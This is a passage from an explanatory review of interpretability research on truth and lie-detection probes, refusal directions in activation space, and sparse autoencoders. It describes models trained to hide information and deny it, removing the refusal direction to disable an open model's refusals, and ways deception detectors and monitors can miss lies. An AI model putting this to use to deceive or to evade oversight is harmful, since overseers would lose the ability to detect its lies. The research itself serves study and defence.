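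These conditions overlap with the tests for readability, use and stability across contexts. The directions that Marks and Tegmark found do fairly well on accuracy and use, and they become more uniform in larger models. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether language models have beliefs. They point out in their earlier paper that tracking the truth helps with many other tasks, so whether a given model does it is largely an empirical question.

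Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, measure incoherence by pairing a claim with its opposite and using CCS to score the answers "Yes" and "No" to each. Their contradiction index multiplies the two "Yes" scores, multiplies the two "No" scores and adds the products, so it is high when a claim and its opposite get the same answer. If "Yes" scores 0.85 for a claim and 0.88 for its opposite, and "No" scores 0.15 and 0.12, the index is 0.77. If "Yes" scores 0.92 and 0.14, and "No" scores 0.08 and 0.86, the index is 0.20. Across 16 models, the larger ones separated claims from their opposites more accurately. But the claims were prejudiced statements and harmless alternatives, so a good score may reflect what a model has learned to treat as acceptable rather than what it represents as true.

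### Probes for lies

A lie detector needs more than a truth direction. *"Did you lie?"* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, counts a false statement as a lie only if the model believes it to be false, which excludes honest mistakes. The study also shows how much the reported performance of lie detectors depends on details.

In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that a linear probe caught at least 96 per cent of deceptive answers with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying a step in the released code that appeared to differ from the published method. The probe scores an answer by averaging over its tokens, but the code set the alarm threshold from the scores of individual tokens. With the threshold set from the scores of whole answers, detection on a dataset of role-playing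 scenarios fell from 96 to 73.2 per cent.

They then compared lies told on instruction with lies that come from training. For the first kind, they told 31 models, with between 2 billion and 1 trillion weights, to lie in response to trivia questions that each model had answered correctly under a neutral prompt. Lies were generally easier to detect in more capable models. For the second kind, they trained 13 models to hide something. One version acts as though the user is a woman, choosing feminine word endings when it translates the user's sentences into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. The researchers kept only answers where the model's written reasoning showed it had the hidden information.

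The table gives median results for three detectors. The first is the probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. The second reads the model's activation at its reply to "did you lie?" The third uses the probabilities of the model's replies to 50 unrelated yes-no questions instead of activations. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged. The ranking score is the chance that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing gives 0.5 on both measures.

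| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | Ranking score, instructed lies | Ranking score, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

A balanced accuracy of 0.52 is very low for an alarm. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, it would mean catching only 5 per cent of lies. The first probe's ranking score of 0.75 shows that it still carries some signal, so part of its failure comes from the threshold, which the researchers had set on ordinary chatbot answers. The "did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 when the researchers only instructed a model to hide the user's gender, so its decline seems to come from the training.

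Another language model that read the written reasoning did best, at 0.82. This comparison favours it, because the researchers had used the same reasoning to decide which answers counted as lies. They did so because nobody can score a lie detector without knowing what the model believes, and finding that out is itself a kind of lie detection. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that earlier studies had trained to deceive, and found little evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. Some may have learned only to produce certain words in response to certain questions.

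They conclude that current detectors could contribute to a wider audit but cannot support 95 per cent confidence in a claim such as "this model does not believe it has a hidden goal". The evaluation did not include models trained to evade the detectors. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) reports that such training can defeat its own method and recommends combining it with other checks.

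A model can also deceive without lying. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) tested three open models and found that some reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false. A probe that only separates true statements from false ones can't detect this kind of deception.

### Opposite day

All of these methods rely on a direction found in one setting keeping its meaning in another. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether this holds within single conversations, mainly using Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google.

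The researchers began with yes-no questions. If "yes" had been the right answer to most of them, a probe could have scored well by detecting the word "yes". To avoid this, they asked a language model to write questions and then rewrite each one so that the opposite answer was correct, and they checked the results by hand. Generic questions, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", should have the same answer in any conversation. Other questions were about the subject of a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective conscious experiences).

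The researchers gave Gemma every question with each answer already filled in and recorded the residual stream as it processed the word "Yes" or "No". They could thus see how the network represents an answer that it wouldn't choose. Logistic regression on the generic questions then gave a factuality direction. If φ(q, a) is the score of answer a to question q along this direction, the margin is the total difference between right and wrong answers:

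margin = Σ [φ(q, right answer) − φ(q, wrong answer)]

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that before a conversation the right answer to a question scores 2 and the wrong answer scores −1, so the margin is 2 − (−1) = 3. If the right answer scores −1 afterwards and the wrong one scores 1.5, the margin is −1 − 1.5 = −2.5. A margin near zero would mean that the direction no longer separates the answers. A negative margin means that it still separates them but in reverse, so a probe would confidently label the wrong answer as factual.

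A simple prompt was enough to reverse the direction for true and false answers. The user told the model that it was opposite day, asked for the opposite of every real answer, and gave two example questions with wrong answers. Gemma's accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0 to 11.8 per cent, and the margin on unseen science questions became negative. A direction for ethical and unethical answers reversed in the same way.

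The direction may therefore have represented, all along, the answer that the model is supposed to give, which is normally the factual one. Lampinen and colleagues addressed this possibility by adding training examples in which the factual answer was not the expected one, much as Marks and Tegmark had done for plausibility. They fitted a new direction on generic questions both with and without the opposite-day prompt. The new direction kept factual answers on the same side in both cases, so Gemma's activations still contained the facts while it was giving wrong answers.

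### Replayed conversations

The main experiment used this more robust direction and replayed finished conversations to Gemma as though Gemma had written the replies. One was a published conversation about whether a model is conscious. In the other, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The second is useful because there is less dispute about whether its claims are true.

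In both conversations, the margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same, while the margin for questions about the topic became negative. Gemma's answers also changed. The table shows the percentage that were correct, counting a denial of conscious experience as correct.

| Questions | No conversation | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
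| The model's identity | 90.0 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | 0 |

Researchers developed truth probes hoping to find the right answer inside a model that gives the wrong one. Here, when the model's answers became wrong, the probe's classifications did too. CCS did no better. Lampinen and colleagues ran it 100 times and kept the 70 runs that classified generic facts well without a conversation, but after a conversation even these often did worse than chance on them.

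A conversation that Gemma itself took part in gave similar results, so the effect does not depend on replaying another model's words. The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and nearly absent in the 4-billion-parameter version. In Qwen3 14B, another company's model, the researchers could repeat only the opposite-day result, because Qwen answered the consciousness questions no better than chance to begin with.

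Stories had much less effect. In one test, the model wrote a science-fiction story at the user's request about a civilisation living inside the sun, and the margin for questions about the sun hardly changed. A story about a language model that becomes conscious and shares the tested model's name shifted the margin more, but still far less than the conversations did.

### A changed concept or a change of role

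These results may mean that the concept itself changed, and the direction that represented factual answers at the start represented something else by the end. Alternatively, the model may have taken on a role, while the direction kept tracking what is true according to whoever is speaking.

Most of the evidence favours the role-play reading, which Lampinen and colleagues also prefer. If the direction had lost its meaning altogether, the margin for generic facts should have moved as well. In a scripted argument between two models, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the margin swung back and forth as Gemma took each side, which looks more like switching roles than learning and unlearning. The stories also support this reading, since a model can narrate fiction without speaking as someone who believes it. When the researchers extended the chakras conversation with an exchange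 in which the model criticised its earlier replies, the margin moved much of the way back, though it didn't become positive again.

One theory would explain why truth directions depend on context. True statements tend to appear near other true statements in text, and false ones near other false ones, so representing which kind of text it is processing helps a model predict what comes next. For example, after many confident claims about chakras, another such claim fits the preceding text.

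The steering results are harder to explain by role alone. The experiment steered Gemma along a direction, found at the token just before the answer, that predicts whether the answer will be "yes". Without a conversation, this made Gemma say "yes" more often, as expected. After the chakras conversation, the same steering made "no" more likely. If only the speaker's opinions had changed, steering should still have made "yes" more likely. The reversal suggests that the later layers were using the direction differently. But steering worked in much the same way before and after the consciousness conversation. The experiment also used a different direction, at a different token, from the one used for the margins, and nobody has yet shown that the model itself uses the margin directions. The evidence comes from a small number of conversations.

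If Gemma is playing a sincere believer in chakras, its false statements are not lies in the sense Cooney and colleagues use, and a lie detector is right not to flag them. But a developer using the detector to catch false answers would miss them. Training a probe on conversations like these might help, as adding opposite day did, but only for the kinds of conversation the developer had thought to include. Testing the probe with basic science questions during a conversation would not be enough, because it keeps working on those questions.

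## Refusal and the recognition of harm

Refusal is easier to study than truth because anyone can tell from a model's answer whether it has declined a request. Developers train chat models to help with ordinary requests and refuse harmful ones, and in 2024 refusal looked like the clearest case yet of a concept that a single direction controls.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) examined 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each one they found a direction that separated harmful requests from harmless ones. When they removed it from the residual stream, the model answered requests it had refused. When they added it, the model refused even harmless requests. Anyone with an open model's weights can therefore disable its refusals by removing this direction, and Arditi and colleagues concluded that current safety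 training is brittle.

The intervention worked both ways and left most other abilities intact, which most truth probes have not been shown to do. It did, however, lower performance on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular misconceptions. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) reports that removing the direction from Gemma 2 9B lowered its score from 61.1 to 52.8. Another limitation, noted in *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, is that the original demonstration was in English.

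Nobody had shown that other directions wouldn't work equally well. It was also unclear what the direction represented, because the harmful requests in the comparison were the same ones the models refused.

### Cones of directions

Wollschläger and colleagues defined what a refusal direction should do, then used optimisation to search for directions that fit the definition. Adding more of the direction should make refusal steadily more likely, and removing it should stop the model from refusing harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones. One direction they found lowered Gemma's TruthfulQA score only to 56.7, so the direction computed from averages probably included something besides refusal.

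They then looked for several such directions at right angles to each other, and required every mixture of them with non-negative weights to work as well:

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ ≥ 0

The mixtures form a cone. With two directions, b₁ = (1,0) and b₂ = (0,1), the cone is the upper right quarter of the plane. It contains (0.6,0.8) but not (−0.6,0.8), which would push against refusal along b₁. All the tested models, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, had cones of up to five dimensions. The effect of a randomly chosen direction from the cone weakened as the number of dimensions rose, and faster in smaller models.

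Five perpendicular directions could still all control the same mechanism. Removing one direction doesn't change an activation's component along a perpendicular direction in the same layer, but later layers may mix the two. Suppose the next layer adds the first coordinate to the second whenever the first is positive. It then turns an activation of (2,1) into (2,3). If we set the first coordinate to zero beforehand, the layer outputs (0,1), so removing the first direction has changed the second coordinate of the output from 3 to 1.

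To state a stricter requirement, Wollschläger and colleagues use cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point the same way:

cos(a, b) = (a·b) / (length of a × length of b)

Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. For a = (1,1,0) and b = (1,0,1), a·b is 1 and each length is √2, so the similarity is 1/2, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. Two directions are "representationally independent" if, at every layer examined, removing either one doesn't change the activation's cosine similarity with the other.

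A direction perpendicular to the original refusal direction failed this test. On 128 harmful requests, removing either one reduced the other in later layers. The researchers then changed their search to penalize such effects and found several directions in succession, each nearly independent of the original and of all those before it. Each affected refusal far more than a random direction did, though later ones had less effect. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several together did more than removing one, as one would expect if they belonged to separate mechanisms.

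The optimiser may have found dormant directions of the kind described earlier, which change the output when pushed but which no text ever sets. Wollschläger and colleagues partly address this concern by constructing text that, when added to a request, lowers the reading along one of the independent directions. Input can therefore reach that direction, but ordinary conversations may never do so, since they optimised the text for this purpose. They also acknowledge that optimising all the directions towards the same target answers may have kept the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

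### Harmful requests and refused requests

It was also unclear what the refusal direction represents. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated harmfulness from refusal by using models' mistakes. Chat models sometimes accept harmful requests and sometimes refuse harmless ones that only sound dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" the lights in a room.

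They recorded activations in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2, all with 7 or 8 billion weights, at two places: the last token of the user's request, and the last of the formatting tokens that follow it, just before the model replies. At each place they averaged the activations for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless requests that it accepted. They then checked which average the misjudged requests resembled more, using

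score = cos(activation, refused harmful average) − cos(activation, accepted harmless average)

When the model misjudged a request, its internal representation at the end of the request depended mainly on whether the request was harmful. Harmful requests that the model went on to accept still resembled other harmful ones at that point. Just before the reply, the representation depended mainly on whether the model was about to accept or refuse, so the same accepted requests now resembled harmless ones.

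Subtracting averages gives a harmfulness direction at the first place and a refusal direction at the second. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions is only about 0.1. Steering along either direction can make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction produced refusals up to 94 per cent of the time and the refusal direction up to 100 per cent, but the harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models.

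Both directions can cause refusals, so they can't be distinguished by counting refusals. Zhao and colleagues therefore devised a task in which recognising harm should lead to a positive reply. After the request, they added a question about whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't. The table shows the typical results for a harmless request.

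| Change to the activations | Reply to the request itself | Reply to the question about harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | Helps | "No" |
| Add the harmfulness direction | Refuses more often | Shifts towards "Certainly" |
| Add the refusal direction | Refuses | Mostly stays at "No" |

For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. A simple preference for certain words could not explain the effect of the harmfulness direction, because it makes the model decline in one task and say "Certainly" in the other. The refusal direction favours a negative reply in both tasks, so it may represent little more than a tendency to begin with "no" or "sorry". Zhao and colleagues suggest that it mainly encodes surface-level cues.

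This difference matters for monitoring because the harmfulness reading can be right when the model's behaviour is wrong. Zhao and colleagues used the reading to detect harmful requests and compared this detector with Llama Guard 3, a separate model that Meta trained to screen requests. When harmful requests used persuasive wording that had succeeded against Qwen2, the detector caught 75 per cent and Llama Guard caught 17.8 per cent. The detector missed the rest partly because some of these requests had lowered the harmfulness reading too. Llama Guard did better against requests that embedded the harmful part in an elaborate frame, catching 91.4 per cent compared with the detector's 53.5 per cent.

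The researchers also trained the models further on 50 to 400 examples of complying with harmful requests. The models began to accept such requests, but the harmfulness reading hardly changed. This is evidence that the reading is stable, though only under a narrow kind of training that never penalised the reading itself. The representation of refusal also changed little even though the models had largely stopped refusing, so it no longer matched the behaviour the researchers had named it after.

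### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models decline requests for reasons other than harm. They may lack information or the ability to draw a picture. A question may also treat them as a person, such as "Why did you hit me?", and the reply then depends on the character training gave the model. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories, including hate speech, help with crimes, unqualified professional advice, incomplete requests and harmless requests that models wrongly refuse. They used Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B.

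In Gemma, the cosine similarity between the directions for two categories was typically 0.4 to 0.6. The highest was 0.92, between hate speech and crime, and the lowest was −0.06, between incomplete requests and wrongly refused harmless ones. These differences are too large to be sampling noise, since directions computed from different sets of 32 requests in the same category had an average similarity of about 0.96 or more. The lowest value may be partly due to the comparison texts, because the category of wrongly refused requests had its own set of benign prompts while the other ten categories shared one.

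A similarity of 0.5 is still substantial, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions would typically have a similarity of about 0.016 in magnitude. The categories also fall into two groups, one for safety and content policy and one for requests that the model can't carry out or understand. This grouping helps reconcile the study with Zhao and colleagues' finding that refusal directions are much alike across types of risk. Four of Joad and colleagues' categories of harmful or inappropriate requests come from one benchmark, and their directions have similarities of 0.73 to 0.92 with each other. The large differences mostly appear when the comparison includes refusals for other reasons.

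The categories also differ in subject matter, so the directions might have tracked topics. Joad and colleagues tested this by rewriting the requests behind a direction to keep the topic but change the natural reason to refuse. After they rewrote safety requests as requests beyond the model's abilities, steering with the new direction raised the number of refusals that cited the model's limits from 6 to 26 out of 50. Four of the six kinds of rewriting shifted the stated reason as intended, so the directions seem to at least partly reflect the reason for refusing.

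Despite their differences, the 11 directions had similar effects on Gemma. At the highest steering strength, each made it refuse at least 98 per cent of harmful prompts and at least 88 per cent of benign ones. The directions differed mainly in the strength they required. With the direction for professional advice, refusals of harmful prompts reached 98 per cent at a strength of 30, when Gemma was also refusing 82 per cent of benign prompts. The direction for incomplete requests needed a strength of 100 to reach 98 per cent, but the refusal rate for benign prompts was then similar, at 88 per cent. There were exceptions, such as the direction for incomplete requests in Qwen, which left both refusal rates near their starting level of about 50 per cent.

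The wording of the refusals did vary with the direction used. Gemma said in every refusal that it was an AI or lacked some ability when it was steered along the direction for questions that treat it as a person. When it was steered along the direction for incomplete requests, 76 per cent of its replies said that it didn't understand. The pattern was weaker in Llama, whose refusals most often cited safety when it was steered along the direction for questions that treat it as a person.

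The two vectors from the cosine example show how this can happen. Suppose the first coordinate determines whether a model refuses, and the other two determine the wording. Pushing an activation 10 units along either (1,1,0) or (1,0,1) raises the first coordinate by 7.1, so the refusal rates are identical. The two directions still lead to different wording, and their similarity is only 0.5. Even (1,1,0) and (1,−1,0), which are perpendicular and so have a similarity of 0, raise the first coordinate equally.

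Counting refusals alone would make these directions look like one concept. Steering can show that refusal depends on some common quantity, but several distinct representations may feed into that quantity, and steering strongly along any of them will change it. The original finding of a single effective direction is therefore compatible with the more detailed structure that later studies found.

Removing a direction distinguishes the categories better than adding one. When Joad and colleagues removed a direction derived from safety refusals, Gemma still refused at most 15 per cent of the prompts it had previously refused in each safety and policy category. In the four categories of requests that it couldn't carry out or understand, it still refused 34 to 45 per cent.

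The categories seem likely to share a large core of features, but its size is uncertain. Joad and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to list the 1,000 features most associated with refusal in each category, and at a middle layer any two lists had between 767 and 977 features in common. But they also report 893 features common to all 11 lists, which is impossible if two of the lists share only 767. All three models were also small, and the researchers make no claim about models with 70 billion weights or more.

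### Removing harm without removing anything else

If several representations underlie one control, an intervention that stops a model from complying with familiar harmful requests may miss unfamiliar ones. In *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) call an intervention faithful if the changed activations no longer encode the harmful concept but still encode everything benign. A faithful intervention should also work on unfamiliar requests. The researchers tested existing methods and found that they often failed on disguised harmful requests, and that a curved boundary separated these from benign requests in activation space.

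When a concept lies along straight lines, a known result says when one can remove it. Let x be the activation, z the label for the concept and P a matrix that edits the activation. No linear probe can recover the concept afterwards if

P × covariance(x, z) = 0

The projection in the toy French and English network satisfies this, because it deletes the one coordinate that varied with language.

In an impossibility theorem for concepts that do not lie along straight lines, Yang and colleagues claim that any edit that completely hides the concept but still lets activations vary must distort them more than replacing every activation with the same average would. The theorem is too strong as stated in the May 2025 version. Suppose one coordinate encodes harm and an unrelated one encodes language. Setting the first to its average hides harm completely, preserves language perfectly, and distorts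 the activations less than averaging both.

Still, hiding whether a request is harmful can require deleting other information. Suppose a request is harmful when two coordinates have the same sign, as in (1,1) and (−1,−1), and benign when the signs differ, as in (1,−1) and (−1,1). Both groups average (0,0), so the difference between their means is zero and gives no direction to remove. Setting the second coordinate to 0 would hide the concept, but it would also delete whatever that coordinate recorded about benign requests. No edit can keep both coordinates and hide the harm, because anyone who knows both signs can tell whether they match.

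Yang and colleagues address this by changing the model so that the concept is easier to remove. Their method, concept concentration, trains a model on answers that name the concepts in a request, check whether any are unsafe, and then help or refuse. They derive that, in a simplified model with one output for the concept and another for the reply, training gathers the information about harm along a single direction. In the two-sign example, this would amount to adding a third coordinate that is high when the signs match, and making the reply depend on it.

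They report that the method made four models of 7 to 9 billion weights more resistant to both familiar and unfamiliar attempts to get around refusal, without reducing their ability in mathematics and programming. They contrast this with circuit breakers, a training method that disrupts harmful representations and can make a model produce nonsense. But the models they trained were ordinary language models without the two separate outputs, a gap they acknowledge. Reasoning aloud about harm might also make a model more cautious without simplifying its internal geometry, so better resistance alone does not confirm their explanation. If the explanation is right, a developer who wants a single, removable concept of harm may have to train the model to form one.

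## Features found by sparse autoencoders

Researchers found the directions for truth, refusal and harm by first choosing a concept to look for. In Othello, linear probes at first failed to find the board because researchers had chosen "black" and "white" instead of "mine" and "yours". A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a long list of features from the activations alone, so nobody has to choose a concept first. Researchers then work out what each feature stands for by looking at the texts that activate it. If these features were the units a model computes with, a developer could check the list for dangerous concepts, including ones nobody had thought to test for.

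### Rewriting an activation as a short sum

The method builds on decades of research into sparse coding, as Barez and colleagues note. It uses a small network with two layers. The first layer, the encoder, takes an activation x and computes a number for each feature:

fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ·x + bᵢ)

The weights wᵢ and the constant bᵢ belong to feature i. The formula turns negative results into zero, so most features are at zero for any given input. The full list of these numbers is the sparse code. The second layer, the decoder, has a direction dᵢ for each feature and rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum, where c is a constant list of numbers:

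x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

This is the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis turned into a procedure. Training adjusts both layers to minimise the average of

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁|d₁| + f₂|d₂| + f₃|d₃| + …)

The vertical bars stand for length. The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second, weighted by λ, is a penalty on active features. The penalty includes the lengths |dᵢ| because training could otherwise shrink it by making every fᵢ tiny and every direction dᵢ correspondingly long.

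For example, an autoencoder with λ = 0.5 might have two features, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and receive the activation (2, 0.1). The code (2, 0.1) reconstructs the activation exactly, so its loss is just the penalty, 0.5 × 2.1 = 1.05. The code (1.8, 0) has an error of 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.05 and a penalty of 0.9, so its loss is lower, at 0.95. Training therefore drops the weak second feature and understates the first. A popular variant, TopK, avoids the understatement by using no penalty and instead keeping the k largest numbers in the code and setting the rest to zero.

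### Claude 3 Sonnet and the Golden Gate Bridge

Until 2024, researchers had mostly tried the method on small models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. They trained three autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. In the largest autoencoder, 65 per cent of the features stayed at zero throughout a sample of 10 million tokens, so about 12 million were active at least once.

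Many features matched recognisable concepts. One responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and more weakly to similar bridges and other tourist attractions. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. Other features responded to security flaws in code, to flattery or to deception. Templeton and colleagues warn against reading too much into these, since knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different.

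When the researchers held the Golden Gate feature far above its normal level, Claude described itself as the bridge and brought the bridge into unrelated conversations. Anthropic let the public talk to this version for a day. A feature found without labels could evidently control behaviour, but not selectively, because raising it also disrupted ordinary answers.

To check what the features meant, Templeton and colleagues had a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well the text fitted the proposed meaning for about 1,000 activations of each of four features. Where a feature was strongly active, the text fitted that meaning. This does not show that the feature is active whenever the text fits its meaning, which an alarm based on the feature would also require.

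### One point, two descriptions

Suppose the first number in a two-number activation stands for "blue" and the second for "square", so that a blue square is (1,1). With features along (1,0) and (0,1), this point has two active features, each with a strength of 1, for a total of 2. Rotating the features by 45 degrees puts them along (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). The same point then has one active feature, "blue square", with a strength of 1.41. Both descriptions are exact, but the penalty is lower for the second.

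For something blue that isn't square, (1,0), the original basis has the lower total instead. It uses one feature with a strength of 1, while the rotated basis uses two with strengths of 0.71, for a total of 1.41. Which basis an autoencoder learns therefore depends on how often blue things are square in its training data. The loss doesn't measure how later layers use colour and shape.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) use a similar example with three colours and three shapes in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. Six features can describe every object, with two active at a time. A larger autoencoder can have nine features, one for each combination, and needs only one active at a time. They tested whether autoencoders find a canonical set of units, which they define as one that is unique, complete and atomic (no unit splits into smaller ones).

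"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether a sparse autoencoder finds a complete set of features. It uses eight autoencoders trained on GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and adds features from larger ones to smaller ones. An added feature that improved the reconstruction of the model's activations contained information the smaller autoencoder lacked, while one that made it worse duplicated information already represented there. The autoencoder with 768 features was incomplete, since 657 of the features in the one with 1,536 had no close counterpart in it, including a feature for the phrase "make sure".

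Leask and colleagues tested whether features can be broken into simpler ones. They trained another autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 features, which rewrote each direction as a sum of about four simpler directions. A feature for Albert Einstein split into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E, among others. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature from five candidates 73 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for guessing. But the parts explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, so whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists may be in the remainder. The parts also resembled the features of smaller autoencoders, which suggests that the features of a larger autoencoder are partly combinations of those in a smaller one. The researchers advise choosing an autoencoder's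 size to suit the task.

### Features that miss their own examples

A broad feature in a small autoencoder often splits into narrower features in a larger one, as when "mathematics" becomes "algebra" and "geometry". This need not cause problems, since one can monitor all the narrower features. Absorption is a worse problem. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues discovered it by studying the first letters of words (*A is for Absorption*, 2024).

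In Gemma 2 2B, one feature seemed to stand for "starts with S". It was active on most words that start with S but not on "short", although the model could spell "short" and an ordinary linear probe detected its first letter. A separate feature for "short" carried that information. Its direction was only about a fifth as similar to the probe's direction as the main feature's was, but it was about five times as active on "short" as the main feature was on other words, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's direction. When Chanin and colleagues removed the part of the "short" feature that lay along the probe's direction, switching the feature off no longer had much effect on the model's answer about the first letter.

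This happens because autoencoders are trained to prefer sparse codes. "Short" always starts with S, so a single feature for both the word and its first letter can replace two active features, just as "blue square" replaced "blue" and "square". Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with four artificial features. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one occurred only together with another, the feature for the more general property stopped responding whenever the specific one was present. They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested on language models, including hundreds released by others, and found more of it in larger and sparser ones.

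Concepts that matter for safety also come in general and specific forms. Suppose an autoencoder has one feature for deception and another for lying about test results. The deception feature could stay at zero for lies about test results. A developer who tested it only on other kinds of deception would see it work well and miss the gap.

### Same data, different features

If features were a model's own units, two autoencoders trained on the same activations should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by changing only the random seed. They matched each feature in one run with a counterpart in the other, once using encoder weights and once using decoder weights. They counted a feature as shared if both methods gave the same counterpart, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

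Two autoencoders trained on Llama 3 8B, each with 131,000 features, shared only 30 per cent of them. On the much smaller Pythia 160M, autoencoders with 32,000 features shared 42 per cent. Even when nine autoencoders were trained on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in any one had no match in the other eight. Some of the unmatched features were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Longer training increased the overlap, but adding features reduced it, so larger autoencoders were not converging on a common set of features.

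Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, reply that much better consistency is possible. They match features in a similar way and average the similarity over all pairs. TopK autoencoders with 16,384 features on Pythia 160M reached an average of 0.80. This average is not comparable with the 30 per cent figure for Llama because it does not show how many pairs pass the 0.7 threshold. An average of 0.80 could come from 70 per cent of pairs with a similarity of 0.98 and 30 per cent with a similarity of 0.38. They also report that 83 per cent of pairs (13,640 of 16,383) had a similarity above 0.58, which is a looser threshold. The model was small, and they had chosen the training settings that gave the most consistent features. Their result shows that careful training helps but does not overturn the Llama figure.

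There is also a theoretical reason to think that separate training runs can find the same features. If every activation is an exact sum of at most k features, and no two different sums give the same activation, then enough suitable data determines the features completely, apart from their order and length. In an artificial test where the autoencoder had the right number of features, the features it learned had an average similarity of 0.97 to the true ones. When it had 160 features for 80 true ones, each run still matched the true features well (0.95), but the runs matched each other less well (0.77). With 80 features for 800 true ones, agreement between runs fell to 0.60. Nobody knows the right number for a language model. Rare features also vary more between runs than common ones. On Pythia, the average similarity between runs was 0.51 for the rarest group and 0.96 for the most common.

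In a much larger experiment, described in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 with different seeds. They called a feature stable if a similar one appeared in the other runs at least 95 per cent of the time, and unstable if one appeared at most 5 per cent of the time. With ten times as much training text as usual, about 8 per cent of the features were still unstable.

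They also compared types of autoencoder, which helps with a disagreement between the two earlier studies. Paulo and Belrose had found that autoencoders with a penalty were more consistent than TopK autoencoders, while Song and colleagues had found the opposite. The table gives results for autoencoders with about 60 active features. JumpReLU autoencoders learn a threshold for each feature and set values below it to zero.

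| Type | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The type of autoencoder with the most stable features rebuilds the activations least accurately. Gerasimov and colleagues partly avoided this trade-off by collecting features from several runs and using the ones that reappeared most often to initialize a new autoencoder. After brief further training, this autoencoder rebuilt the activations nearly as well as a normal one.

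Each unstable feature matters little on its own. Unstable features are active less than half as often as stable ones and tend to respond to word fragments, capital letters and punctuation. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, to allow for their lower frequency, and removing the unstable ones still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. However, these measurements average over ordinary text, so a feature for a rare and dangerous behaviour could contribute almost nothing to them.

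The directions of the unstable features still lie in much the same region of activation space from one run to the next. In the blue square example, one run might learn (1,0) and (0,1), and another the rotated pair. The individual features differ, but both pairs span the same plane. With a rotation of 45 degrees, the closest features still have a similarity of 0.71, just enough to count as a match, but in four dimensions a comparable change of basis can reduce this to 0.5. In an artificial test, 80 features spread over the whole space reappeared in nearly every run, while 20 confined to a plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

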